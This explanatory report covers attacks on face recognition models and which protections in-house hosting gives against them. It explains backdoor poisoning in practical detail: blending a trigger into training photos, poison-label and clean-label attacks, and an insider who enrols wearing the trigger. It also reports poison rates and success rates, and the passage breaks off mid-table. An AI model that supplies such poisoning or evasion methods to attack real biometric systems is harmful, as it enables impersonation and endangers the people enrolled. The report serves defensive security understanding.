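# Poisoning, inference and adversarial attacks on face recognition models, and what in-house hosting does against them

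## How does a face recognition system work, and where can it be attacked?

A face recognition system is software that compares pictures of faces and decides whether they show the same person. People use it to unlock their phones, airports use it to check travellers against their passports, employers use it to open doors, and police forces use it to search stored photographs for a suspect. Current systems use neural networks, which learn the task from millions of labelled photographs.

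Because face recognition systems learn from data, they are open to attacks that ordinary software is not. An attacker can tamper with the photographs a network learns from, probe the finished network for facts about the people in those photographs or in the operator's database, or alter a face so that the system identifies it as someone else's. Each attack enters the system at a different point, so the risk to operators who run the model on their own machines and control its training data depends on the attack, although they often regard it as small.

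### From camera image to match

Suppose Anna, an employee, walks up to a door with a camera. *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers from the French company Thales and the research institute Inria study attacks on complete systems, describes a typical system as a chain of five parts. The image of Anna's face passes through them in order.

The face detector is a neural network that takes the whole camera picture, scaled to 640 by 640 pixels. For each face, it outputs a box (four numbers) and the positions of five landmarks, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth (ten numbers). An alignment step then turns and scales the face until the landmarks sit in standard places. In the system Le Roux and colleagues built, the eyes always land a third of the way down the picture, at 30% and 70% of its width. The alignment step uses geometry rather than a neural network,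 and it relies entirely on the detector. If the landmarks are wrong, the aligned face is crooked, and every later part of the system works on that crooked face.

Next, the antispoofer, a network that takes a 224 by 224 pixel crop, classifies the face as either a live person or a photo, screen or mask. If the face is classified as fake, the system stops. Otherwise, the feature extractor turns a smaller crop, 112 by 112 pixels, into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. The system identifies a face by the direction of this list, treated as a vector in 512-dimensional space. No single number represents a feature such as the nose or jaw. The matcher compares the vector's direction with those of the vectors stored in the gallery and declares a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

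The detector, antispoofer and extractor run in sequence, so an impersonator has to get past all three. Le Roux and colleagues therefore compute an attack's success rate on the whole system as the product of its success rates against each part. An attack that gets past them 90%, 50% and 90% of the time (made-up figures) works on the whole system in only about 40% of attempts. But an attacker can also choose which network to corrupt. The three are trained separately, each on its own data, and Le Roux and colleagues found that corrupting any one of them can be enough.

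### The people enrolled and the people in the training data

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures the error rates of commercial biometric software. Its *A Tale of Two Errors* explains the basic terms using a phone as an example. During enrolment, when the owner sets up the phone, it takes pictures of the owner's face and stores a mathematical representation of it, called a template. At each later unlocking, the phone makes a new representation and compares it with the template. This comparison is called verification, or one-to-one matching, and it only checks whether the person is who they claim to be.

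Identification, or one-to-many matching, starts without a claimed identity. The system compares the new face with everyone in the gallery and returns the most likely candidates. This is harder because each comparison is another chance of a false match. If a system wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons, a stranger has about a 10% chance of matching somebody in a gallery of 1,000 people, and about a 63% chance in a gallery of 10,000. This calculation treats the comparisons as independent, and NIST warns that real search systems are more complex than repeated one-to-one matching. Gallery size still affects the error rate, so NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), which examined one-to-many matching of airport travellers, states the rate of false identifications as a function of both the threshold and the number of people enrolled.

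Anna's template comes from her enrolment photo, but the extractor that produced it was trained on photos of other people. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), which introduced one of the standard training methods, used 5.8 million images of about 85,000 people and removed anyone who also appeared in its tests. In this approach, called open-set recognition, the extractor learns a general way of placing faces and then applies it to people it has never processed. A company can therefore enrol a new employee in seconds without retraining anything.

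Attacks on a face recognition system can harm two groups of people. Photos of the people in the training set left traces in the network's weights, though these people may never have heard of the operator. People in the gallery have templates stored in a database. An intruder who copies the gallery learns nothing directly about the training set, and an attacker can poison the training set without access to the gallery.

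### How the extractor learns

Developers train the extractor to identify the people in the training set, since they cannot train it directly on strangers. To do this, they add a classification layer on top of the extractor, which holds one vector of 512 numbers for each person. The layer assigns a photo to the person whose vector is closest in direction to the photo's embedding.

Plain training of this kind separates the identities only roughly. That will do for naming known people, but new faces then fall too close together. Angular-margin losses deal with this by making the exercise harder than the real task. A loss is the number that training tries to make small. For a single photo, the ArcFace loss of Deng and colleagues is

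$$\text{loss} = -\log\frac{T}{T+R}, \qquad T = e^{s\cos(\theta+m)}, \qquad R = \sum_{k} e^{s\cos\theta_k}$$

θ is the angle between the photo's embedding and the vector of its true identity, and θ<sub>k</sub> is the angle between the embedding and the vector of another identity *k*. *T* is the score of the true identity, and *R* is the sum of the scores of all other identities. The fraction acts as the probability that the layer assigns to the true identity. When it is close to 1, its logarithm and the loss are both close to 0. Training minimizes the average of this loss over a batch of photos.

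Deng and colleagues set the margin *m* to 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, and add it only to the angle between a photo and the vector for its true identity. Suppose a photo is 40 degrees from its own vector and 60 degrees from the nearest rival. Without the margin, the photo is clearly closer to its own vector, so the loss is almost zero and training has little effect on it. With the margin, the 40 degrees count as almost 69, so the rival counts as closer and the loss is large (about 8.7, if this is the only rival). The photo has to come within about 31 degrees of its own vector just to draw level with the rival. Over millions of photos, the margin packs each person's embeddings into a tight cluster with empty space around it.

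The scale *s*, which Deng and colleagues set to 64, multiplies every cosine before the exponential so that the probability of the correct identity can come close to 1. A cosine can never exceed 1, so without scaling, the correct identity's term would be tiny compared with the denominator, which sums over 85,000 identities. Even an embedding that lay exactly on its own identity's vector and at right angles to all the others would get a probability of about 0.00003.

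Neither number has to be exact. Deng and colleagues tried margins from 0.4 to 0.55, and accuracy on their three test sets changed by a fraction of a percentage point. CosFace instead subtracts the margin from the cosine, and SphereFace multiplies the angle by it. Angular-margin losses remain standard. Öztürk and Marcel (2026) used them for all 180 face recognition models they trained for *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry*, a study of what such models retain about their training data.

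After training, developers remove the classification layer and deploy only the network beneath it. The deployed extractor outputs only an embedding, without names or a probability for each known person. This matters when reading research on attacks, because much of it studies classifiers that do output such probabilities. Le Roux and colleagues complain that most earlier work on hidden triggers in face recognition tested such classifiers, which real systems no longer resemble.

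The discarded layer holds a vector for each person in the training set. Deng and colleagues found that the angle between this vector and the centre of that person's embeddings in the training data was only about 14 degrees on average. A saved copy of the model from the training run, with the layer still attached, therefore contains something close to a template for every person in the training set.

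### Comparing two embeddings

The matcher measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings **a** and **b**:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

Systems usually scale every embedding to length 1, which reduces the formula to multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. In a made-up example with three numbers instead of 512, Anna's template is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the extractor outputs (0.48, 0.64, 0.60) when she comes to the door. The similarity is 0.6 × 0.48 + 0.8 × 0.64 + 0 × 0.60 = 0.80, an angle of about 37 degrees. With a threshold of 0.5, the door opens.

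Three more attempts against the same template make the difficulty plain:

| Face at the door | Embedding | Similarity | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, good light | (0.48, 0.64, 0.60) | 0.80 | match | match |
| Anna, poor light | (0.60, 0, 0.80) | 0.36 | refusal | match |
| Ben | (0.80, 0, 0.60) | 0.48 | refusal | match |
| Carla | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0.22 | refusal | refusal |

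At a threshold of 0.5, the system rejects Anna in one of her two attempts, a false rejection rate (FRR) of 50%, and admits neither stranger, a false acceptance rate (FAR) of zero. At 0.3 it always admits Anna but also admits Ben, so the FRR is zero and the FAR is 50%. No threshold gets all four attempts right, because Ben scores higher than Anna does in poor light. Changing the threshold only trades one type of error for the other, so avoiding both requires a better extractor or better lighting.

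Real evaluations do the same with far more data. NIST computes millions of similarity scores, separates same-person comparisons from different-person comparisons, and calculates both error rates at each threshold. It calls these the false match rate and the false non-match rate. NIST gives one false match in 10,000 and one false refusal in 100,000 as an example of a good setting for a phone.

NIST points out that all of these figures assume people present themselves honestly. A FAR of 1 in 10,000 describes how often a random stranger gets in by chance, not how often a prepared attacker succeeds. The threshold still matters to an attacker, who must bring an embedding within 60 degrees of Anna's template at a threshold of 0.5, but only within about 73 degrees at 0.3. An operator who lowers the threshold to reject employees less often therefore also makes an attack easier.

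### Where attacks enter

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's reference taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, sorts attacks partly by stage (training or deployment) and partly by aim. Face recognition also has an enrolment step, which falls under deployment in this scheme because the network is already trained. Enrolment deserves its own row, though, because whatever enters at that point stays in the gallery and influences every later comparison.

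The aims in the taxonomy are an integrity violation (the system makes wrong decisions of the attacker's choosing), an availability breakdown (legitimate users lose the service) and a privacy compromise (the system leaks information). Crossing stages with aims gives a rough map:

| Stage | Wrong decisions | Loss of service | Leaked information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Data poisoning, including backdoors | Poisoning that ruins accuracy for everyone | Little leaks yet, but the network takes in what may leak later |
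| Enrolment | A manipulated face enters the gallery | Bad templates that lock people out | Templates become a target for theft and inversion |
| Use | Adversarial examples | Inputs that make the model slow | Membership inference, attribute inference, theft of the model |

Data poisoning means altering or adding training data so that the model misbehaves. Its most selective form is the backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and later inputs, which is a considerable burden for the attacker.

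An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has deliberately altered to make a correctly trained model give the wrong answer. The attacker doesn't need access to training. In face recognition, the attacker may attempt impersonation, which means matching another person, for example to get through a locked door. The other option is evasion, which means failing to match one's own template, for example to avoid being identified by a watchlist.

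In membership inference, an attacker tries to learn whether a given person or image was in the training data. In attribute inference, the attacker tries to learn a fact about a person that the system was never meant to disclose. Template inversion rebuilds a face image from a stored template, so it threatens the people in the gallery rather than those in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues note that even if a developer uses cryptography to keep the training data confidential throughout training, the finished model can still leak information about that data to anyone who interacts with it.

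Attacks on availability get the least attention of the three. An attacker can carry them out through poisoning or by submitting inputs that increase a model's computing time. The second method requires only the ability to submit queries, and researchers have demonstrated it in several areas of computer vision and language processing.

Adversarial examples differ from several better-known frauds, though they overlap with them. In a presentation attack, somebody shows the camera a photo, a screen or a mask. If the attack succeeds, the extractor may have worked perfectly, since a good photo of Anna does look like Anna, and the antispoofer is the part that failed. A morphed passport photo blends two faces so that both people match it, and an injection attack feeds forged video or images into the software behind the camera. An adversarial example contains an alteration calculated to make the network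 produce a wrong result, however it reaches the system. If the alteration is printed on a pair of glasses, it also meets the broad definition in NIST's glossary entry *Presentation Attack*, and if it arrives in a digital file that bypasses the camera, it fits NIST's entry *injection attack*.

The frauds on record tend to use crude methods. ID.me, a face recognition service that several US states used to check benefit claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. Vassilev and colleagues report that people wore masks or used deepfakes and pictures of others, and that a man later passed the checks using wigs as part of a $2.5 million fraud. They classify these cases as evasion, along with adversarial examples, but nothing in their account suggests that anyone calculated a perturbation against the matching network.

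### What the attacker knows

The difficulty of these attacks depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the model. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, architecture and training data. With black-box access, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access falls between the two, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Researchers study the white-box case mainly to see how a system performs against the strongest possible attacker, so white-box success rates don't predict how often a burglar would succeed.

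In face recognition, "observing outputs" can mean very different levels of access. Öztürk and Marcel count an attacker who receives complete embeddings as black-box, and one who also knows the scale *s* and margin *m* from training as grey-box. Their black-box attacker gets 512 numbers for every picture, while somebody standing at Anna's door learns only whether it opens. Vassilev and colleagues use black-box both for attacks that use a model's scores and for those that use only its final decision, though they call the second setting more restrictive. Le Roux and colleagues use the term for an attacker who can poison the training data but cannot change the training procedure, which is far more power than a visitor at the door has.

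An attacker's knowledge is also distinct from their capability. Someone with a full copy of the weights may be unable to alter the deployed model, while a supplier of training photos may be able to poison the model without seeing its weights.

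## What does in-house hosting change for an attacker?

Suppose Anna's employer trained its own extractor on photos it collected. It runs the extractor on a server in its building, keeps the only copy of the weights there, and connects the server only to its door cameras. An attacker has no weights from which to calculate an adversarial example against this network, and nowhere to send pictures to find one by experiment. The attacker would have to break into the company's storage to poison the network. Finding out whose faces trained it would require embeddings, which never leave the server.

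The attacker's remaining option is to test attacks at the door. Doing this repeatedly is difficult because every attempt takes time and happens on camera, and a string of refusals may bring a guard. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use interfaces that already exist for normal use, so an operator who offers no such interface removes the most practical route. This is the strongest argument for in-house hosting, and much of it is correct.

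The protection from in-house hosting depends on four separate controls: secret weights, private queries, training by the operator, and vetted training data. Running a model on one's own machines, with no public copy or interface, provides only secret weights and private queries. It doesn't ensure that the operator trained the model or that anyone vetted the training data, though the word "in-house" can suggest both.

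### The four controls

Guarding the server keeps a model's weights secret only if outsiders can't get them elsewhere. If a company downloads a free extractor from the internet and runs it on a guarded server, an attacker can download the same file and read the weights.

Queries are private if outsiders can't send pictures to the model and read the answers. Queries to a face recognition door can't be completely private, because anyone who stands in front of the camera sends the model a picture and sees whether the door opens. The operator can only limit the number of attempts and the detail of each answer. If an attack needed 10,000 answers (a made-up figure), a web service that accepts ten pictures a second would supply them in about 17 minutes, but an attacker at a door that takes ten seconds per attempt would have to stand there for almost 28 hours.

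The detail in the system's output matters as much as the quantity. An embedding of 512 numbers contains 16,384 bits if the system stores each number in 32 bits, while a yes or no contains at most one bit. A similarity score lies in between, but an attacker can use it to measure progress. Ben, the stranger from the earlier example, scored 0.48 against Anna's template, just below the threshold of 0.5. If the terminal displays that score, Ben can put on a pair of glasses, check whether the score rises, and keep whatever helps. If he sees only that the door stays shut, he can't tell whether the glasses brought him closer. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore advises operators in its *Machine learning principles* to return only the output that users need, and to give detailed values only to trusted maintainers.

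A company that trains its own model keeps outsiders out of the training process. Someone who controls the training code can plant a backdoor without altering any photos, and Vassilev and colleagues consider this a particular danger when training is outsourced. Downloading a finished model carries a similar risk. The NCSC describes a demonstration in which researchers altered a language model to give false output, then uploaded it to a public model library disguised as a clean copy of a popular model. A company that trains its own extractor avoids this risk only if it starts from scratch. Adjusting somebody else's network is cheaper, but the new model may inherit whatever that network has learned.

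Training data is vetted if the operator has good reason to trust the source of each photo and label. A company can train a model on its own hardware and still not control the data, because the photos may come from a collection that strangers scraped from the web. The NCSC observes that people often rely on third-party datasets because collecting and labelling data is expensive. A person checking the 5.8 million images used to train ArcFace, at one second each, would need about 40 working weeks and might still not recognise a poisoned photo.

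In practice, vetting therefore means checking sources and protecting files from later changes. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies recommend checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents that come out different if somebody alters the file. A matching checksum shows only that the file has not changed since the operator first computed the code, so a photo poisoned before then still passes the check.

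### Who holds what in the usual arrangements

Operators usually choose among four arrangements, which differ in who holds the weights, who can send queries and who chose the data:

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can send queries | Who chose the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cloud service | The provider | Any customer | The provider |
| Vendor's model on the operator's premises | The vendor, the operator and perhaps other customers | The operator's staff, and people at the cameras | The vendor |
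| Model on a terminal or phone | The vendor and, in some form, everyone who has the device | Anyone who has the device | Usually the vendor |
| Model trained and run by the operator | The operator | The operator's staff, and people at the cameras | The operator |

InsightFace, which sells face recognition models, offers the three arrangements that involve a vendor. *Trust, Privacy & Responsible Face AI* describes a cloud service to which customers send images or embeddings, a version for the customer's own servers, and a version for phones and terminals. With the server version, images and embeddings stay on the customer's machines in normal operation. InsightFace also promises not to train its general models on customer data without a written agreement.

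These promises protect Anna's photo and template, but they don't apply to the photos InsightFace had already chosen to train the extractor. InsightFace says its training data may include "widely used public research datasets" as well as licensed, privately collected and synthetic images. A business customer can ask for a statement on how the company governs this data, but can't choose or inspect the data through such a statement. Running a vendor's model in-house therefore keeps the operator's queries private without giving it control over the model's training.

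Hosting a vendor's model in-house doesn't ensure that its weights stay secret. If the vendor installs the same model at a hundred companies, an attacker can steal it from the least secure one, and the other 99 may never notice. A model on a terminal is even more exposed, because an attacker can buy the terminal. Encryption and protected chips may prevent the attacker from reading the weights, but the attacker can still test faces on the device unobserved, with no limit on attempts except those the device itself enforces.

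Buyers of such systems include governments. GOV.UK One Login, the British government's service for signing in to public services, compares a selfie and a short video from the user's smartphone with the photo on an identity document, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *GOV.UK One Login* algorithmic transparency record, a public notice about a tool that a public body uses. The trade publication Biometric Update reports in *UK lays out privacy policy for One Login identity verification* that iProov handles these checks with two subcontractors, Veriff and Inverid. The service belongs to the government, but the pictures come from phones it doesn't control, and suppliers do the matching.

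Only an operator who trains and runs the model can have all four controls, and even that operator can give one up by retraining the model on its users' data after deployment. The NCSC warns that this gives attackers a new way in, because people who may be untrusted can then change how the model behaves. If Anna's employer retrained its extractor every month on faces captured at the door, every visitor would contribute to the training data.

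### What each attack needs

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities that attacks depend on. An attacker may control the training data, the labels, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs at the time of use, or may be able to query the model. The four controls cover all of these except the inputs, because a camera at a door has to capture the face of anyone who walks up to it, including people the system should refuse.

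Keeping the weights secret doesn't stop anyone from changing them. Even if an operator trains the model itself and protects the training, an attacker who can change the finished file can make that protection useless.

The following table shows what each attack requires and which control would remove it if that control worked perfectly:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Control that removes it |
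|---|---|---|
| Poisoning that ruins accuracy | Write access to training data | Vetted data |
| Backdoor | Write access to training data, training code or weights, then a place before the camera | Training by the operator and vetted data together |
| Membership inference | Weights or embeddings, and photos of the people in question | Secret weights and private queries together |
| Attribute inference | An embedding of the person | Private queries, unless somebody copies the gallery |
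| Template inversion | Stored templates, and the extractor or a similar one | None; protecting the gallery is a separate task |
| Copying the model | Many answers, preferably embeddings or scores | Private queries |
| Adversarial example calculated from the weights | The weights, and a place before the camera | Secret weights |
| Adversarial example found by trial and error | Scores or yes/no decisions, and many attempts | Private queries, in part |
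| Adversarial example made on a surrogate model | A similar model, and a place before the camera | None |

Defending against some attacks requires both keeping the model's weights secret and restricting access to its query interface. In membership inference, for example, an attacker can get embeddings from a public interface or use a stolen copy of the extractor to produce as many as they want.

Template inversion and surrogate attacks remain possible even with all four controls. The gallery stores the templates, and an operator can train a model impeccably and still leave that database exposed. InsightFace tells customers that embeddings are sensitive biometric data that need protection, even where they replace stored photos. In a surrogate attack, the attacker prepares the altered face on another extractor and only then presents it to the operator's system, so the outcome depends on how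 similarly the two networks respond to it.

### Hosting in official guidance

In its *Machine learning principles*, the NCSC comes close to endorsing the argument for in-house hosting. It says that a web-hosted system with public source code "may need more defensive measures than a closed, proprietary system" behind a controlled interface. It also advises operators to minimise what an adversary knows, because attackers often begin with reconnaissance. Details of architecture, performance and training data all help them.

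The same NCSC document recommends that models return as little as possible, but adds that some techniques for evading a model, or inferring things about it, work from its output alone, though they are technically harder. Its advice on data is stricter than arguments for in-house hosting usually imply. It says operators should use untrusted data only as a last resort, because researchers have tested methods for finding poisoned examples mainly in academic settings. If an operator can't vet the people who label the data, the NCSC suggests dividing the dataset so that no single labeller has access to all of it.

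The NSA's guidance *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) applies most directly to a vendor's model on the operator's premises. The NSA wrote it with the NCSC, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, chiefly for organisations that run "externally developed AI systems on premises or in private cloud environments". The agencies give these organisations a long list of security measures to take, even though they already host the model themselves.

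The NSA and its partners recommend storing model weights in isolation, limiting access to a few privileged users and requiring two people to be present for sensitive operations. They want interfaces to return only what a task requires, which makes it harder to reconstruct training data from the answers. They also advise operators to ask the vendor for a threat model, which describes the attacks the developer anticipated, and to inspect an imported model in a separate, secured area before using it. The agencies recommend a network security mindset that "assumes a breach is inevitable or has already occurred", so an operator who follows their advice can't treat the server's location as a sufficient defence.

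In *AI Data Security*, the NSA and its partners give the same recommendations on training data to operators "whether running on premises or in the cloud". They reason that a model learns its decision logic from data, so an attacker who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. For operators that buy a finished model, they suggest asking the developer to certify that the training data contained nothing known to be compromised. Such a certificate rules out datasets with a recorded problem, but a careful attacker tries to poison data without being detected.

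Another paper by the NSA and its allies, on the AI supply chain, covers hidden backdoors in models. TechInformed reports in *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* that the paper advises organisations to quarantine and test outside data before moving it into internal systems.

Privacy regulators ask organisations for impact assessments, which set out the risks of processing personal data before the processing begins. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) expects these assessments to cover security thoroughly. In *Information security and integrity*, it also asks organisations to assess risks specific to AI models, such as data poisoning, model inversion, data leakage and model theft. Stating in the assessment that the system runs in-house would partly address model theft, but it would not show where the training data came from.

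### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have distrusted arguments from secrecy since the nineteenth century. In 1883, the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of requirements for military ciphers, including that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if an enemy obtains it. Only the key, a short piece of information, has to stay secret. This is practical advice because enemies capture machines, employees change sides, and an army can replace a key in a moment but needs years to replace a whole system.

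Secret weights protect a system less well than a secret key, because an attacker doesn't need an exact copy of them. An extractor that is only similar to the one Anna's employer uses may be good enough to prepare an attack, whereas a key has to be exactly right. The weights are also hard to replace. Embeddings from two different networks are generally not comparable, so the company would have to train a new extractor and then compute a new template for every employee. The faces that the system checks are hardly secret either, since Anna shows hers to everyone she meets.

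Modern cryptographers can also publish their methods safely because, as Vassilev and colleagues note, they can often prove them secure under stated conditions. No such proofs exist for the machine learning algorithms in wide use, and most defences are trusted because they seem to work. An operator who gives up secrecy therefore has no proven protection to rely on instead.

The best reply to Kerckhoffs in the case of face recognition is that secrecy still makes attacks harder, and an operator with no proof of security has good reason to use whatever protection is available. This is compatible with his principle, since he objected only to depending on a secret design. A sensible operator would keep the weights secret and then test the system as though an attacker had them.

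Keeping a model's weights secret gives less protection if the company adapted the model from a public network, because most of what the weights contain is already public. The first version of the NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) explains that an attacker who learns which network was used can develop an attack on a surrogate adapted from the same network. The attack is then more likely to transfer to the company's model, because the two models share many properties. The attacker may identify the network from a research paper or a marketing brochure, so the NCSC advises organisations to review such material before releasing it.

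### The case of Aadhaar

India's identity system, Aadhaar, shows how far apart the four controls can be in practice. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs it, uses face recognition for authentication and deduplication. Authentication is a one-to-one check against a given Aadhaar number. Deduplication is a one-to-many search for each new applicant, so that nobody receives two identities.

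Few operators have a stronger claim than UIDAI to have built their own technology and trained their own models. A release from India's Press Information Bureau (PIB), *UIDAI's AI-Powered Aadhaar Face Authentication sees over 130.5 Crore transactions* (2025), describes the authentication software as "developed in house". UIDAI developed its face, fingerprint and iris models for deduplication with the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, according to PIB's *The Invisible Shield* (2026).

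Face authentication is nevertheless far from a closed system. It works on Android and iOS phones, and 102 public and private organisations used it by the spring of 2025. PIB counts more than 1.3 billion transactions between October 2022 and March 2025, with over 152 million in the last month, or almost five million a day. Each is in effect a query that gets an answer. UIDAI can still limit repeated attempts against a single Aadhaar number, but it has no one supervising the camera, and an attacker's failed attempts are a tiny part of the daily traffic.

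Deduplication looks more like in-house hosting, but it too has to accept pictures of strangers. An attacker seeking a second identity would want evasion, because they must avoid matching the template stored for the first. An altered face might help, but UIDAI's fingerprint and iris models give it two more chances to catch the applicant.

In the 2025 release, UIDAI describes face authentication as "safe against any video replay attacks and static photo authentication attempts". Later that year, it sought tools to detect deepfakes, masks and spoofing in Aadhaar face authentication, in real time or close to it, through a notice from the government's Digital India programme that invited applications until 15 November 2025. The earlier claim did not cover masks or deepfakes, but spoofing normally includes photos and replayed videos, so UIDAI evidently did not consider even that problem solved.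 In January 2026 it launched a new Aadhaar app with liveness detection, as Biometric Update reports in *UIDAI rolls out home-grown biometric deduplication platform, ID document verification* (2026).

Neither PIB release mentions poisoned training data, membership inference or adversarial examples, or identifies the photos UIDAI used to train its models. UIDAI may have tested for all of these attacks privately. Thephrase "developed in house" establishes who built the software, but not where the training photos came from or what attacks a stranger with a phone could carry out.

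## How does poisoned training data plant a backdoor in a face recognition model?

Suppose a supplier sells Anna's employer a collection of training photos. The supplier has pasted a small sticker onto some of the faces and labeled all of those photos with one person's name. The company trains its extractor on the collection, measures the usual error rates, finds them normal and installs the extractor at the door. The extractor then produces almost the same embedding for anyone who wears that sticker, whatever their face looks like.

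The sticker is the trigger of a backdoor, and the company has trained that backdoor into its own weights.

### What the attacker does to the photos

To put a trigger into a photo, the attacker blends it with the pixels underneath. For each pixel in the area that the trigger covers,

$$p' = (1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\,t$$

where *p* is the brightness of the original pixel, *t* is the brightness of the trigger at that point, and α is the trigger's opacity, between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the trigger hides the face beneath it completely. At α = 0.3, a pixel with a brightness of 200 under a black part of the trigger becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 0 = 140. A fainter trigger is harder for a person checking the photos to notice, but it also gives the network a weaker signal to learn from.

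Le Roux and colleagues used two kinds of trigger. A patch, such as a small pattern or a pair of glasses, covers at most 10% of the face, and an attacker can print and wear it. A diffuse trigger, in their case a pattern of stripes, covers the whole face. They concede that diffuse triggers are hardly usable in real life, but the stripes produced most of their highest success rates on complete systems.

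An attacker can poison training photos with or without changing their labels. In a poison-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to photos of many different people and relabels them all as one chosen person. A careful checker could spot these photos because the faces don't match the name. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to photos of the chosen person, so every label stays correct and a checker could notice only the trigger itself. This teaches the network a weaker link between the trigger and the person, because it can already recognise the person from the face and relies less on the trigger.

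An attacker who merely wants to ruin the extractor can mislabel photos without any trigger, but ordinary accuracy tests will then show the damage.

### Why extractors seemed harder to attack

The method dates from 2017, when Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg stamped a patch onto training images and changed the labels in *BadNets*. In the same year, Chen, Liu and colleagues used a pair of glasses as the trigger in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, aiming to impersonate a particular person. The face recognition models in this line of work were classifiers with a fixed list of names, so the trigger only had to raise the score of one name on the list for the attack to succeed.

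The extractor at Anna's door has no such list, because developers discard the classification layer after training. A trigger that means "person number 4,711" looks useless if person 4,711 isn't in the gallery. Le Roux and colleagues describe one earlier attempt to backdoor extractors, by Unnervik and colleagues, in which the extractor gives a particular attacker wearing the trigger the embedding of a particular victim. Both people had to be in the training data, so the attack is poorly suited to a company that enrols new employees every month.

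But the classification layer shapes the network beneath it before developers delete it. In a poison-label attack, the loss pulls photos of many different people towards the layer's vector for one identity, and only the trigger is common to all those photos. The network can reduce the loss by mapping the trigger, rather than any facial feature, to that vector's direction, and this mapping remains after the vector is deleted. The margin in the loss also pushes other people's clusters away, which leaves the backdoor's region of the embedding space mostly free of other identities.

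### An insider enrols with the trigger

An attacker needs a template to match, so a region without one is useless. In the all-to-one attack, an insider supplies the template by enrolling while wearing the trigger. Anyone who later wears the same trigger matches the insider's record.

The three-number embeddings from the door example can illustrate the attack, with made-up figures. Dave, an employee who has taken a bribe, enrols with the sticker on his cheek, and the poisoned extractor stores (0.10, 0, 0.995) as his template. Ben then comes to the door wearing the same sticker. His embedding is now (0, 0.14, 0.99). Its similarity to Dave's template is about 0.99, far above the threshold of 0.5, so Ben gets in as Dave. Its similarity to Anna's template is only 0.11, so the sticker wouldn't get him in as Anna.

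Le Roux and colleagues were the first to show this by data poisoning alone on extractors trained with angular-margin losses. They know of one earlier paper on all-to-one attacks against open-set systems, which warned that no defence existed. They poisoned five extractor designs, from the small MobileFaceNet to the larger ResNet50, and measured how often each matched two different people who both wore the trigger. With poison-label patches on 5% of the photos, the attack succeeded 100% of the time for all five designs on all seven test sets.

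Normal testing would have given little warning. The clean MobileFaceNet judged 99.6% of pairs correctly in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set, and the version with the patch backdoor judged 99.5% correctly. On a harder test set, at a strict threshold with a FAR of 1 in 10,000, the backdoored version rejected 20.1% of genuine pairs, compared with 15.3% for the clean one. But GhostFaceNetV2, another of the five, rejected fewer genuine pairs after poisoning, so an operator couldn't treat a change of that size as a sign of a backdoor.

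Clean-label attacks did much worse than poison-label attacks. The patch succeeded between 0.1% and 13.7% of the time and the stripes between 6% and 84%, depending on the extractor and the test set. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the clean-label attacker poisoned only 30% of one person's photos. In the ArcFace training set, that would be about 20 photos, compared with 290,000 for the poison-label attack. One clean-label trigger, a mask, succeeded 100% of the time, but it was based on an adversarial mask that also fools clean extractors, so the poisoned photos may have contributed little.

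### Master faces, which need no insider

A drawback of the all-to-one attack is that it needs an insider. A "master face" attack would not need one, because its trigger would make the wearer match people who had enrolled honestly. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021) demonstrated a forerunner of this attack on siamese networks, which take two faces as input and classify them as the same person or different people. Such a network can learn to output "same person" whenever it detects the trigger.

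An extractor processes one face at a time, so it has to place the triggered face near everybody at once. Le Roux and colleagues tried to achieve this by putting the trigger on photos of many people and shuffling the labels at random, with little success. The highest success rate was 15.2%, with stripes as the trigger, on the weakest extractor (GhostFaceNetV2) and one of the seven test sets. The same model averaged about 6% across all seven. The two best extractors, IR-SE-50 and ResNet50, never reached 4%.

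Geometry explains much of why master faces fail. A good extractor gives unrelated people embeddings that lie roughly at right angles. If the templates in a gallery of 100 people were exactly at right angles, the squares of the similarities between any one embedding and all 100 templates would add up to at most 1. Each match at a threshold of 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to that sum, so no face could match more than four of the 100, though four might be enough for a determined attacker. Real templates are only close to right angles, so a face could match somewhat more people, especially if a weak extractor places different people's embeddings close together. The failure of master faces is still more reassuring than most negative results in this field, because it doesn't depend only on attackers lacking a good method.

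### How few poisoned photos are enough

Le Roux and colleagues repeated the poison-label patch attack on MobileFaceNet with fewer and fewer poisoned photos. They trained in batches of 1,024 photos, and the network's weights change a little after each batch. The right-hand columns below convert their poison rates into photos, using the 5.8 million images of the ArcFace training set as the example:

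| Poison rate | Success rate over seven test sets | Poisoned photos in 5.8 million | Poisoned photos per batch, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 290,000 | 51 |
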